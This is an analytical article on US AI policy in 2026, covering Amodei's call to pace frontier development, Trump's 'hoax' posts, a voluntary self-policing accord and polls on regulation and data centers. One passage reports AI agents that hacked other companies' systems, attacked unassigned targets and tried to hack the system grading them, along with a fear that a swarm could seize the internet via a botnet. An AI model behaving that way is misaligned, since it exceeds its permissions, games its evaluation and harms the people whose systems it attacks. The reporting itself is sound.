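The company leaders wanted the government involved because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and so does a country. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to go first. A government can require all the companies in its territory to keep to the same pace, but only if it can check that they do. Unlike a company, it can also negotiate with other governments.

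OpenAI backed the idea as a company. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes OpenAI's statement that AI might one day accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

### 12 September: Amodei's essay

Amodei went further on Saturday 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to start slowing the improvement of their models now. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

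Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he was worried that the agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

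By "pacing" Amodei did not mean a halt to training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps, and each one asked something of governments:

- Every leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.
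- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

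Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wrote on social media that they agreed on the need for a slower pace, according to the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers, "which rarely agree on anything", took nine hours to line up behind the idea. Agreeing that the pace should slow is much less than accepting Amodei's plan, however. Altman asked the government for help with international coordination.

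When Trump answered Amodei in September, he was responding only to a general request for the government to get involved, not to a bill. In November, Amodei expanded his proposals into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### 14 September: "I am the Hoax Buster"

Trump first responded that weekend by saying that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. On Monday 14 September he published six posts on his social network, Truth Social. His central claim was that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" and doing other bad things was a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that in another post he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and described the fears as "even wilder" than the investigation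 into his links with Russia.

Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. As proof, he said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. These interventions are hard to describe as hands-off, and Trump was defending his discretion to intervene against a company while rejecting general rules that would bind all of them.

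Trump also argued that a slowdown would help China, which he called the only party happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. He questioned the company leaders' motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

One explanation for the leaders' request, which the signatories of the July letter had already given, is that a rule for everyone removes the penalty for being careful. A less flattering one is that large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork that would put a small competitor out of business. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that people had accused him of this motive before. David Sacks, who still advised Trump on AI after leaving the White House, offered a third explanation. According to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the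 alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election and with competition from freely available models.

"Hoax" seems a poor description of the July attack, because OpenAI disclosed it and had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing failure of its own security. Amodei's prediction about the next 6 to 12 months is harder to assess because it depends on how quickly the models improve and whether their behaviour improves too. Someone could accept OpenAI's account of the attack and still think Amodei is far too pessimistic.

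Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought people were exaggerating the risks. Trump phoned him that Monday while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang had a financial interest in the question, since a slower industry would probably buy fewer chips. AI-related shares had already slipped that morning.

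On China, Altman gave almost the opposite answer to Trump's, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Amodei acknowledged the competition and claimed that a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead. But he made agreement with authoritarian governments the last of his three steps and doubted how much agreement was possible.

### A new name, a promised force and a meeting with Xi

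Trump posted about AI twice more on Saturday 19 September. In the first post, he invited his followers to vote on a new name for artificial intelligence, with "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence as the options. In the second, he described the campaign against AI as a Democratic hoax that had begun with attacks on data centers, and promised an "AI Force" and an AI czar. The czar position had been vacant since March, according to *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026).

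Opposition to data centers was much broader than that. Stan cites a New York Times/Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters in which 61% opposed building data centers to power AI, including 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. Leubsdorf (2026) recounts in an opinion column, *Trump's adamant AI stance*, that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas and a Trump supporter in a close race for re-election, ordered a moratorium on data centers, and that Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a pause in construction. Trump's posts conflated local objections to data centers with fears of losing control of AI.

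The following week Trump told the United Nations he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Seventeen Democratic senators had urged him to use his meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, two days later to seek a deal to slow AI development. Trump instead said AI should stay "exactly where it is". Xi spoke of preventing the abuse of AI and keeping it under human control.

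Xi risked nothing by speaking and did not commit China to any limit, but his words weaken the suggestion that Beijing was simply pleased to see Americans worry about AI. China's minister of state security had also warned, on 13 September, that AI endangered China's own security. Neither statement shows whether China would slow down if the United States did, and Trump passed up an opportunity to find out.

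### 29 September: the self-policing accord

Trump then invited the executives to lunch. On Tuesday 29 September he met leaders of the largest technology companies at the White House, together with Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House. Afterwards he announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as Trump himself and six executives:

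- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia
- Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX

Trump posted the text on Truth Social that evening. In it, the companies promise to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor", who assesses whether the controls are working. Each company also sets up a board committee to evaluate the reports of its internal and external auditors.

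These arrangements closely resemble the way large American companies check their financial accounts, but the law does not require them and the AI accord has no penalties. Companies listed on the stock exchange must by law have their accounts checked. A public body inspects the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison.

When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that he told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said that in the coming days, after consulting the industry, he would name someone to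 oversee the agreement. So when the accord was signed, nobody had the job of enforcing it, and a company that broke it faced no specified penalty.

Amodei signed the accord, but he got much less than he had asked for. Its external auditor might provide some of the scrutiny he wanted from embedded evaluators, but the auditor assesses a company's controls, while the evaluators would work inside the company all the time and examine how it trains its models. The reported promises concern reviews and include little about speed, the subject of his essay. After the meeting he told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion".

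The accord was still a change of tone for Trump. Two weeks earlier he had called fears of AI a hoax, and now he had signed a document saying it may make sense, over time, to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". Rugaber and colleagues write that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about the technology. But the policy itself hardly changed. Participation was voluntary for the companies, as it had been in the government's testing scheme in June.

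The same day, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Trump's reason was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, which is what many people warning about AI fear.

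### 4 October: the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the promised force on Sunday 4 October, five days before the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos interviews began. He called it the Super Intelligence Force and said it would "ensure that America continues to lead the World", as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Its task is to coordinate the government's work on AI, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads its four members, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

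Trump did not say what powers the force would have. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that he said it would protect and improve American lives but outlined no specific actions or oversight. Trump had cited the Space Force as his model in September, but Congress created the Space Force by law, as a branch of the armed forces with its own personnel and budget. Clayton's team could bring agencies together and might have considerable influence inside the government, but it could not order a company to delay a model unless an existing law allowed that.

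### What the September polls found

Two widely quoted figures from mid-September probably do not measure the public's reaction to Trump's "hoax" posts. On 14 September CNN's data analyst Harry Enten said that Trump's net approval on AI was −34, down from about −25 in March, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). A week later, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) reported the ratings from the University of Massachusetts Amherst poll of late August, which were 57% negative and 23% positive, also a net of −34. Enten was very likely using the same poll, whose interviews ended more than two weeks before Trump's posts.

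On 15 September, the day after the posts, YouGov asked its online panel about Trump's handling of "artificial intelligence". The question in YouGov's *Do you approve or disapprove of the way Donald Trump is handling* (2026) did not mention regulation, safety or the companies' appeal.

A more detailed survey began the same day. *Trump and AI* (2026) gives the summary results of an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, drawn from web panels and interviewed on 15 and 16 September. It lists no sponsor, which is a weakness because an advocacy group might choose the questions or publish only the results that suit it. The pollster weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and an attention check, which tests whether people are reading the questions. The published margin of error is 4 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 600 people.

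19% approved of Trump's handling of "AI policy", 52% disapproved and 29% were not sure. "AI policy" is a little narrower than "artificial intelligence" because it refers to what the government does, but we still can't tell which policy people had in mind. The table adds the two-way share and compares it with the same figure for Trump's presidency as a whole.

| Likely voters | Approve on AI policy | Disapprove | Not sure | Two-way disapproval, AI policy | Two-way disapproval, presidency |
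|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 52% | 29% | 73% | 62% |
| Democrats | 4% | 86% | 10% | 96% | 96% |
| Independents | 15% | 50% | 36% | 77% | 66% |
| Republicans | 40% | 18% | 42% | 31% | 23% |

Among voters with an opinion, Trump did 11 points worse on AI than on his presidency overall, so general dislike of him can't explain the whole result. The gap comes from independents and, less certainly, from Republicans, whose 8-point difference could be partly sampling error. Democrats add nothing to it because nearly all of them disapproved of him on both questions. Enten had put Trump's net rating on AI among independents at 61 points below zero, but it was 35 below in this poll. Estimates for independents vary a lot because the samples are small and pollsters define independents differently.

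The survey also asked voters what they prioritised most on AI, and 76% chose safety while 12% chose innovation. The parties differed only slightly, with 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans choosing safety. The question didn't mention any downside to safety, which made it an easy answer, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of voters would accept slower growth or a smaller lead over China.

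Most voters (55%) thought Trump put innovation first, and 13% thought he put safety first. Among Republicans, the figures were 42% and 28%. Many Republicans thus thought Trump's priority differed from their own, yet only 18% disapproved of his AI policy. The largest group of Republicans, 42%, were undecided, even though he was posting about AI constantly that week.

Public opinion may not have changed between September, when disapproval was 52%, and October, when it was 67%, despite the accord and the new task force in between. Almost everyone in the October poll gave an opinion, whereas the September poll had unsure voters. If those voters had been made to choose, and had split the way their group in the September table did on Trump's presidency, total disapproval would already have been about two-thirds under any plausible mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

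The "hoax" posts did not produce an obvious jump in disapproval either. Two-way disapproval was 71% in the Amherst poll in late August and 73% in this survey. The polls differ in wording and in whom they interviewed, which could easily hide a shift of a few points but not a collapse in Trump's standing on AI. Most of the public's disapproval seems to have been in place before the executives asked him for a slowdown in September.

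## October 2026: what the poll asked and what it found

The October poll surveyed 2,545 adults from Ipsos's KnowledgePanel online between 9 and 13 October. ABC News published Trump's overall rating and the midterm figures on 18 October and the AI results on 21 October, less than two weeks before the election.

Besides Trump, the AI questions covered AI's effects on society and on people's own lives, its risks and benefits, federal regulation, data centers and the two parties. The answers help to interpret the 67%, which shows that most people were unhappy but not what they were unhappy about.

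### Disapproval of Trump and demand for regulation

Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate the growth and development of the technology, according to the ABC News story that WOND Radio reprinted. International Business Times' *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (2026) gives the exact figure for disapproval of Trump's "management of the technology" as 67%. The regulation figure may also have been 67%, but "two-thirds" could equally mean 66%.

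Thirty percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 22% thought the government was doing "about the right amount" to regulate it. Another 10% to 13% of adults either thought the government was doing too much or skipped the question. ABC News did not report those two groups separately, so at most about one adult in eight thought the government regulated AI too heavily.

Counting only those people would probably understate support for Trump's policy. He had already removed Biden's rules, so someone who liked the result would probably choose "about the right amount". Together, the two groups who support the existing level of federal regulation or want less of it make up no more than about a third of adults.

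| Group | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | Say the federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 67% | about two-thirds |
| Democrats | 92% | 80% |
| Independents | 75% | 66% |
| Republicans | about 32% (estimate) | 54% |

ABC News didn't report how Republicans as a whole rated Trump's handling of AI, so the table contains an estimate. About six in ten Republicans in the poll counted as MAGA Republicans, and 80% of them approved, so at most 20% disapproved. Among other Republicans, 49% approved and 50% disapproved. Combining the groups gives 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50%, or 32% disapproval. The true figure could be a point or two away because "about six in ten" is rounded.

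Democrats and Republicans were about 60 points apart on Trump's handling of AI but only 26 points apart on regulation. A person's party would predict their view of Trump's performance quite reliably, but much less reliably whether they wanted more regulation, since most people in every party did.

The two majorities also can't consist of exactly the same people. Among Republicans, 54% wanted more regulation and about 32% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so at least 22% wanted more regulation but didn't disapprove of his handling. Conversely, at least 12% of Democrats and 9% of independents disapproved of his handling without saying that the government regulated AI too little. These are the minimums consistent with the published percentages, and the real figures could be much larger.

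It would therefore be wrong to report that 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's "refusal to regulate" AI. That phrase does not appear in the ABC News story as a question or an answer, and the claim combines a rating of the president with a separate judgement about the federal government. International Business Times came closer when it reported that majorities of both parties "want stronger federal oversight", which is the reporter's reasonable paraphrase of "not doing enough".

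### What the wording leaves uncertain

ABC News paraphrased both questions without quoting them, so their exact wording is uncertain. This matters more for the question about Trump, because "handling" can mean many things. A teacher in Utah told Ortutay and Sanders, who were reporting on the AP-NORC poll, which also found 67%, that there was "no handling of the issue" except letting companies do whatever they wanted. The teacher equated handling AI with regulating it, but other people may not have.

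Only about 3% of adults neither approved nor disapproved, so the October poll probably had no "not sure" option for this question. If so, the 67% includes people who had hardly thought about Trump and AI but had to choose between approving and disapproving.

The order of the questions could have affected the regulation result. Someone who has just considered whether AI might eliminate jobs or cause human extinction is probably more willing to say that the government should do more. The ABC News story covers the risks before regulation, but journalists often rearrange results, so the poll may have used a different order. Even if the risk questions did come first, they seem unlikely to account for a lead of more than 40 points for "not enough" over "about the right amount".

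A more serious limitation is that people could answer "not doing enough to regulate" for many different reasons. A parent might want age checks on chatbots, an engineer might want the government to test every advanced model, and a farmer might want limits on data centers. The word "growth" in ABC News's paraphrase could easily bring data centers to mind. The result shows that most people wanted more federal regulation of some kind. The surveys from the spring and summer are more useful as evidence about specific rules, such as mandatory testing.

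ABC News also did not mention any downside of regulation when it described the question. Some of the 54% of Republicans who wanted more regulation would presumably have answered differently if they had been asked to weigh safety against competition with China, as Politico's respondents were in the spring.

### Trump's AI rating compared with his other ratings

Trump's overall rating in the same poll was almost identical to his rating on AI. ABC News reported that a record share of Americans disapproved of him, 66%, one point below the figure for AI. That difference is well within the margin of sampling error. His ratings on the economy and prices were worse:

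| Subject of the rating | Disapprove of Trump |
|---|---|
| Cost of living | 77% |
| Inflation | 75% |
| The economy | 70% |
| Artificial intelligence | 67% |
| Work as president overall | 66% |

The most likely explanation for the AI figure is that many people applied their general opinion of Trump to a subject they knew less about. In the same poll, 72% of adults said things were heading in the wrong direction, and 48% said they were "not as well off" as when Trump became president, the highest share in either of his terms. People that dissatisfied with the president are unlikely to approve of his AI policy unless they have a particular reason to like it.

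But people did make distinctions when they felt strongly about an issue. Disapproval of Trump's handling of the cost of living was 11 points higher than disapproval of him overall, so at least 11% of adults disapproved of the first but not the second. For AI, the equivalent minimum is 1%. If anger about AI had greatly reduced Trump's support, his AI rating would probably have been closer to his cost-of-living rating.

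But the two totals could be nearly equal even if some people judged Trump's AI policy separately from his overall performance. Suppose 8% of adults disliked Trump but thought he was right to let the AI industry grow, while 9% liked him but worried about where AI was going. The groups would almost cancel out, and the AI rating would again be one point worse than the overall rating. Only a table showing how each person answered both questions could rule this out, and ABC News did not include one in its story.

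The one-point gap is much smaller than the gap in the September survey, in which likely voters with an opinion were 11 points more negative about Trump's AI policy than about his presidency. Part of the difference arises because the September figure left out people who were unsure. That excluded 42% of Republicans but only 10% of Democrats, which made the remaining group more Democratic and the AI rating worse. In October almost everybody gave an answer, so few Republicans were left out.

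The two polls agree closely within each party. Among Republicans with an opinion, 31% disapproved of Trump's AI policy in September and about 32% disapproved of his handling of AI in October. Among independents with an opinion, the figures were 77% and at least 75%. The surveys used different panels and slightly different questions, and the September survey covered only likely voters, so such close agreement is partly luck. It is still further evidence that opinion of Trump on AI changed little between the two polls.

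The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos polls can't show whether Trump's rating on AI worsened between April and October, because the April poll did not include one. His overall disapproval rose by four points over that period. His AI rating may well have worsened by a similar amount, but it could also have been just as bad in April.

Because Trump's AI rating is so close to his overall rating, the regulation question is better evidence of what people think about policy. It is about what the government does and, in ABC News's account, does not name Trump. Party feeling still affects the answers, as it did for Quinnipiac's similar question in March, so the parties may actually differ over AI rules by less than 26 points.

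### Republicans outside the MAGA movement

Non-MAGA Republicans split evenly on Trump's AI record, the clearest sign in the poll that it troubled some of his own party. The sample probably included only about 300 of them, so the poll can't show whether more of them approved or disapproved. But their approval was 31 points lower than that of MAGA Republicans, a gap much too large to be due to sampling error.

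AI may not be the cause of non-MAGA Republicans' discontent. They are presumably less attached to Trump in general and might have divided similarly over other issues. ABC News did not report their overall opinion of him, which would be the natural comparison.

About one in ten voters "somewhat" disapproved of Trump's presidency, but they still preferred the Republican candidate in the House race by 58% to 34%. More than half of Republicans wanted more AI regulation, yet 96% of Republican likely voters supported their party's candidate.

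### Risks and benefits

Among adults, 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Far more called it "extremely" bad (17%) than "extremely" good (2%). Adults under 30 were the most likely to think it was bad, at 65%, compared with 59% of people in their thirties and 53% of those 40 and over.

People were less gloomy about AI in their own lives. Half said it was good for them personally, and 49% said it was bad. So at least 8% of adults thought AI was bad for society but not for themselves. They might like using a chatbot at work but still support regulation because they worry about what AI is doing to other people's jobs or to their children's education.

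Republicans were more positive about AI than other groups. They viewed its effect on society favourably by 51% to 47%, and 57% thought it was good for them personally. But 54% wanted more regulation, so some must have wanted it even though they thought AI was good for society. People often take the same view of technologies such as cars and medicines. The overlap suggests that support for oversight extended beyond people hostile to AI.

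The pollsters also asked how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects. The table shows the share of adults who saw a "high risk" of each harm or a "big chance" of each benefit. ABC News reported that majorities in every party saw a high risk of hacking and job losses, but it did not give exact numbers for these majorities or party figures for every benefit.

| Possible effect of AI's growth | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
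|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | | | | |
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | majority | majority | majority |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | majority | majority | majority |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| **Big chance** | | | | |
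| Everyday tasks become easier | 34% | 29% | 33% | 42% |
| The United States dominates AI technology | 30% | 25% | 27% | 41% |
| People become more productive | 20% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Many new jobs appear | 13% | 9% | not reported | 17% |

Hacking ranked first, less than three months after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. The attack may have influenced the result, but people have worried about hackers for decades, and there is no earlier result for the same question to compare it with. The administration had also done more about hacking than about any other risk in the table. Its June order set up voluntary tests of models' cyber capabilities, but those tests did not cover the other risks.

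Most Republicans wanted more regulation, and their reasons probably have more to do with security, work and personal independence than with the distribution of wealth. Majorities of them saw a high risk of hacking, job losses and dependence on AI for decisions, while far fewer were worried about inequality, the subject on which the parties differed most.

The 33% who called human extinction a high risk did not necessarily expect AI to kill everyone. People judge a risk partly by how bad the outcome would be, so someone might reasonably call a 5% chance of extinction high but a 5% chance of a hacked database quite low. Even so, 24% of Republicans gave this answer less than a month after Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He had not persuaded his whole party, though the share might have been higher before his posts.

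Respondents appear far more convinced of AI's risks than of its benefits, but the pollsters' answer options may exaggerate the difference. International Business Times reported that more than six in ten people saw a "high or very high" risk to jobs, while ABC News called the same result "high risk". If the International Business Times wording is right, the risk figures combine two answers, while the benefit figures count only the most optimistic one. A "big chance" is also a demanding standard. Only 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, but just 38% saw little or no chance, which leaves about four in ten in between.

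Just over half of respondents (52%), and 42% of Republicans, saw little or no chance that AI would create many new jobs. This pessimism is harder to explain away because it doesn't depend on how the pollsters defined a "big chance". Even allowing for the difference in scales, many more people expected AI to destroy large numbers of jobs than to create them.

Trump defended his light touch by arguing that slowing AI down would help China, but only 30% of adults, and 41% of Republicans, saw a big chance that the growth of AI would lead to American dominance in the technology. This suggests that most adults were not confident of the benefit he offered in return for accepting AI's risks. It doesn't show that they rejected his goal, since someone can doubt that the United States will dominate AI and still want it to stay ahead of China.

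### Data centers

Most adults (66%) opposed building new data centers in the United States, while 30% supported it. Support was highest among MAGA Republicans, at 53%.

Opposition rose to 72% when the question concerned people's own communities. The small size of the increase suggests that most opponents also object to data centers elsewhere in the country. Local opposition was 81% among Democrats, 76% among independents and 58% among Republicans. The Republican figure was slightly higher than the share of Republicans who wanted more AI regulation.

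Rural residents were the most opposed to a data center nearby, at 78%, compared with 72% in the suburbs and 69% in cities. They were more opposed even though rural areas vote heavily Republican and Trump promoted such projects, perhaps because rural residents are much more likely to live near a proposed site. Among adults under 30, 80% were opposed, compared with 69% of those 65 and over.

Rising electricity bills may be part of the reason people object to data centers. In the same poll, 57% of adults described their home energy and utility costs as unaffordable, up from 45% in February, according to ABC News. Data centers can't explain the whole increase, because the war in Iran had pushed up fuel prices over the same period and other household costs had become less affordable too. Still, people who struggle to pay their electricity bills have a reason to object to a large new user of electricity.

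Trump strongly supported data centers, arguing that they enriched communities and helped the country compete with China. Some of the 67% who disapproved of his handling of AI were probably thinking of his support for data centers, and may have had no opinion about whether the government should test AI models.

### Which party people trusted on AI

When asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 49% of adults chose neither, 26% the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 6% both equally. This question went to a random half of the sample. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos published the question's full wording, so it does not have the same uncertainty as the questions on Trump and regulation. It came early in the questionnaire, in a list of 13 issues that followed several questions about the midterms, so the poll's other AI questions could not have influenced the answers.

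| Issue | Democrats | Republicans | Both equally | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 44% | 21% | 4% | 30% |
| Cost of living | 38% | 24% | 4% | 34% |
| The economy | 37% | 28% | 5% | 29% |
| Immigration | 37% | 35% | 4% | 24% |
| Reducing corruption in government | 32% | 23% | 4% | 41% |
| Crime | 30% | 35% | 9% | 25% |
| Artificial intelligence | 26% | 19% | 6% | 49% |

Each party had its lowest share on AI out of the 13 issues, while "neither" had its highest, at 49%, eight points above its share on corruption. Some of the people who chose "neither" probably distrusted both parties on AI, perhaps because they thought politicians didn't understand the technology or were too close to the companies. Others may not have known what the parties stood for, and "neither" was the natural choice for them because the question had no "not sure" option.

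The Democrats had pulled ahead since April, when the parties were nearly level at 19% and 18%. Their share rose by seven points and the Republicans' by one, and about half of adults trusted neither party in both polls. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a Democratic gain that large. The gain could reflect Trump's response to the AI executives in September, but the Democrats had also become more popular generally, with their lead among registered voters in the House race growing from five points to eight over the same period.

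The Democrats' advantage on AI was modest compared with public support for a check on the president. In the same poll, 59% of adults wanted Democrats to control the next Congress "to act as a check on Trump", and 35% wanted Republicans to control it to support Trump's agenda. Therefore, at least a third of adults wanted a Democratic Congress but did not name the Democrats as the party they trusted more on AI.

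## The White House reply and the case for light regulation

The Trump administration answered calls for more regulation by arguing that AI makes the country richer and more secure, and that heavy rules would endanger both. International Business Times contrasted this message with the public's concerns in the October poll. The same argument was already the premise of the July 2025 Action Plan, a list of 90 initiatives that included more data centers and fewer federal rules, according to Denver7's *Trump admin unveils AI plans*. In a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, Brent Gardner of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns against regulation, praised the plan for removing "regulatory roadblocks" and reversing what he saw as Biden's attempt to control AI development centrally.

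The case for light regulation addresses only some of the worries in the poll. It is about growth, jobs, data centers and competition with China, and it gives much less reassurance to people who feared human extinction or losing the ability to make decisions without AI. The administration could at least point to its June order in response to fears of hacking, which were the most common.

### Growth and jobs

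AI companies spend heavily on chips, servers and buildings, and that spending counts towards economic output straight away, whether or not AI later makes anyone more productive. Fortune (2025) reported that economists had spent much of the year explaining how AI was powering US growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Barack Obama, produced the best-known estimate. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. Without that investment, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%.

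That figure probably overstates AI's contribution. It includes ordinary business computing, and it does not subtract imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so if a company spends $100 million on servers, including $80 million on imported parts, GDP rises by only $20 million. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, argued in early 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to US growth in 2025, largely because so much of the equipment came from Asia. Furman also warned against reading his figure as the growth the country would have lost without AI. Without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have encouraged other investment, which might have made up about half the difference.

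The cost of regulation depends on how much investment a particular rule would prevent, which even the highest estimate does not show. The growth argument is strong against a moratorium on data centers, which stops construction directly. It is much weaker against a safety test before a model's release, which delays some revenue but doesn't stop anyone from building a data center.

The administration could reply that investors pay for data centers because they expect to profit from future models. If the government can delay a release, it can also block one, and investors may demand a higher return to cover that risk. This is plausible, but the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slower pace in September. Their businesses would bear much of the cost, so they evidently thought it was bearable, although smaller competitors might not agree.

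The jobs argument has not convinced the public. In April 2026, 56% of voters told Fox News that AI mostly hurt job creation in the United States, and 21% said it helped. On the national economy, 42% saw its effect as negative and 27% as positive. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively poll finds* reports a Bentley University and Gallup survey in which nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, while 6% expected it to increase them.

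People who worry that AI will eliminate jobs could be wrong. Earlier technologies created occupations that nobody had predicted, and a truck driver losing a job is easier to picture than a job that doesn't exist yet. But investment in AI can also raise GDP while employment falls, so evidence of growth doesn't address worries about work.

### Trump's defence of data centers

On 31 August 2026, Trump wrote that a community would refuse a data center only if it wanted to end up "backwards and poor". He said those that wanted to be "successful and rich", with jobs and far lower taxes, should "let Data Reign", according to ABC13 Houston's *'Let Data Reign'* (2026). International Business Times' *Trump Warns Cities Against Rejecting Data Centers* (2026) reported that he also called data centers a "Golden Goose" for the economy.

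Virginia has more data centers than any other state. A December 2024 study by its legislature's audit commission found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contractors. Construction employs far more people, with up to about 1,500 workers on site at the peak, but it usually ends within a year or two.

Trump's claim about taxes is better supported. The commission found that data centers provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with established data center industries. Loudoun County, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, has repeatedly cut its property tax rate as that revenue has grown. Data centers help a county's budget because they contain very expensive taxable equipment and don't add students to its schools.

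However, few places can expect to become another Loudoun. States and counties also compete for data centers by offering tax breaks, which reduce the benefit. Virginia's sales tax exemption for the industry was worth more than $900 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Whether a community gets "far lower taxes" depends mostly on the deal its officials negotiate, and Trump's advice to welcome every project would weaken their bargaining position.

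Electricity is the other large cost. The Virginia commission found that data centers were paying their full share of power costs at the time, but that their growing demand would probably raise other customers' bills. It estimated that a typical household served by Dominion, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, adjusted for inflation.

The administration's answer to this problem was also voluntary. In July 2026 the White House was planning to bring together utilities and data center developers to pledge not to pass the costs on to the public, according to *White House to Rally Utilities, Data Centers for AI Power Cost Pledge* (Perrotta, 2026). A developer could honour such a pledge by paying for its own power plants and grid connections. But state regulators approve most household electricity rates and decide how to divide the cost of a new power line among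 customers. A pledge would help households only if the regulators wrote it into those decisions.

Opposition to local data centers was already growing before Trump's August posts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of adult citizens opposed new data centers in their area in June and July, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Most Republicans (54%) were opposed. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 72% opposed local data centers. The two surveys may have offered different answer choices, so the increase between them is uncertain, but nothing suggests that Trump had won many people over.

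### The cost of different state laws

A company that sells an AI product nationwide might have to follow 50 sets of state rules. The rules could conflict, and even if they didn't, the company would have to review them all. That would be harder for a small company, which can afford fewer lawyers than Google.

State AI laws are too new for good data on their costs, so the best comparison is with privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws would cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. The estimate assumes that every state passes its own law, which had not happened, and the foundation wanted a single federal law to replace the state laws.

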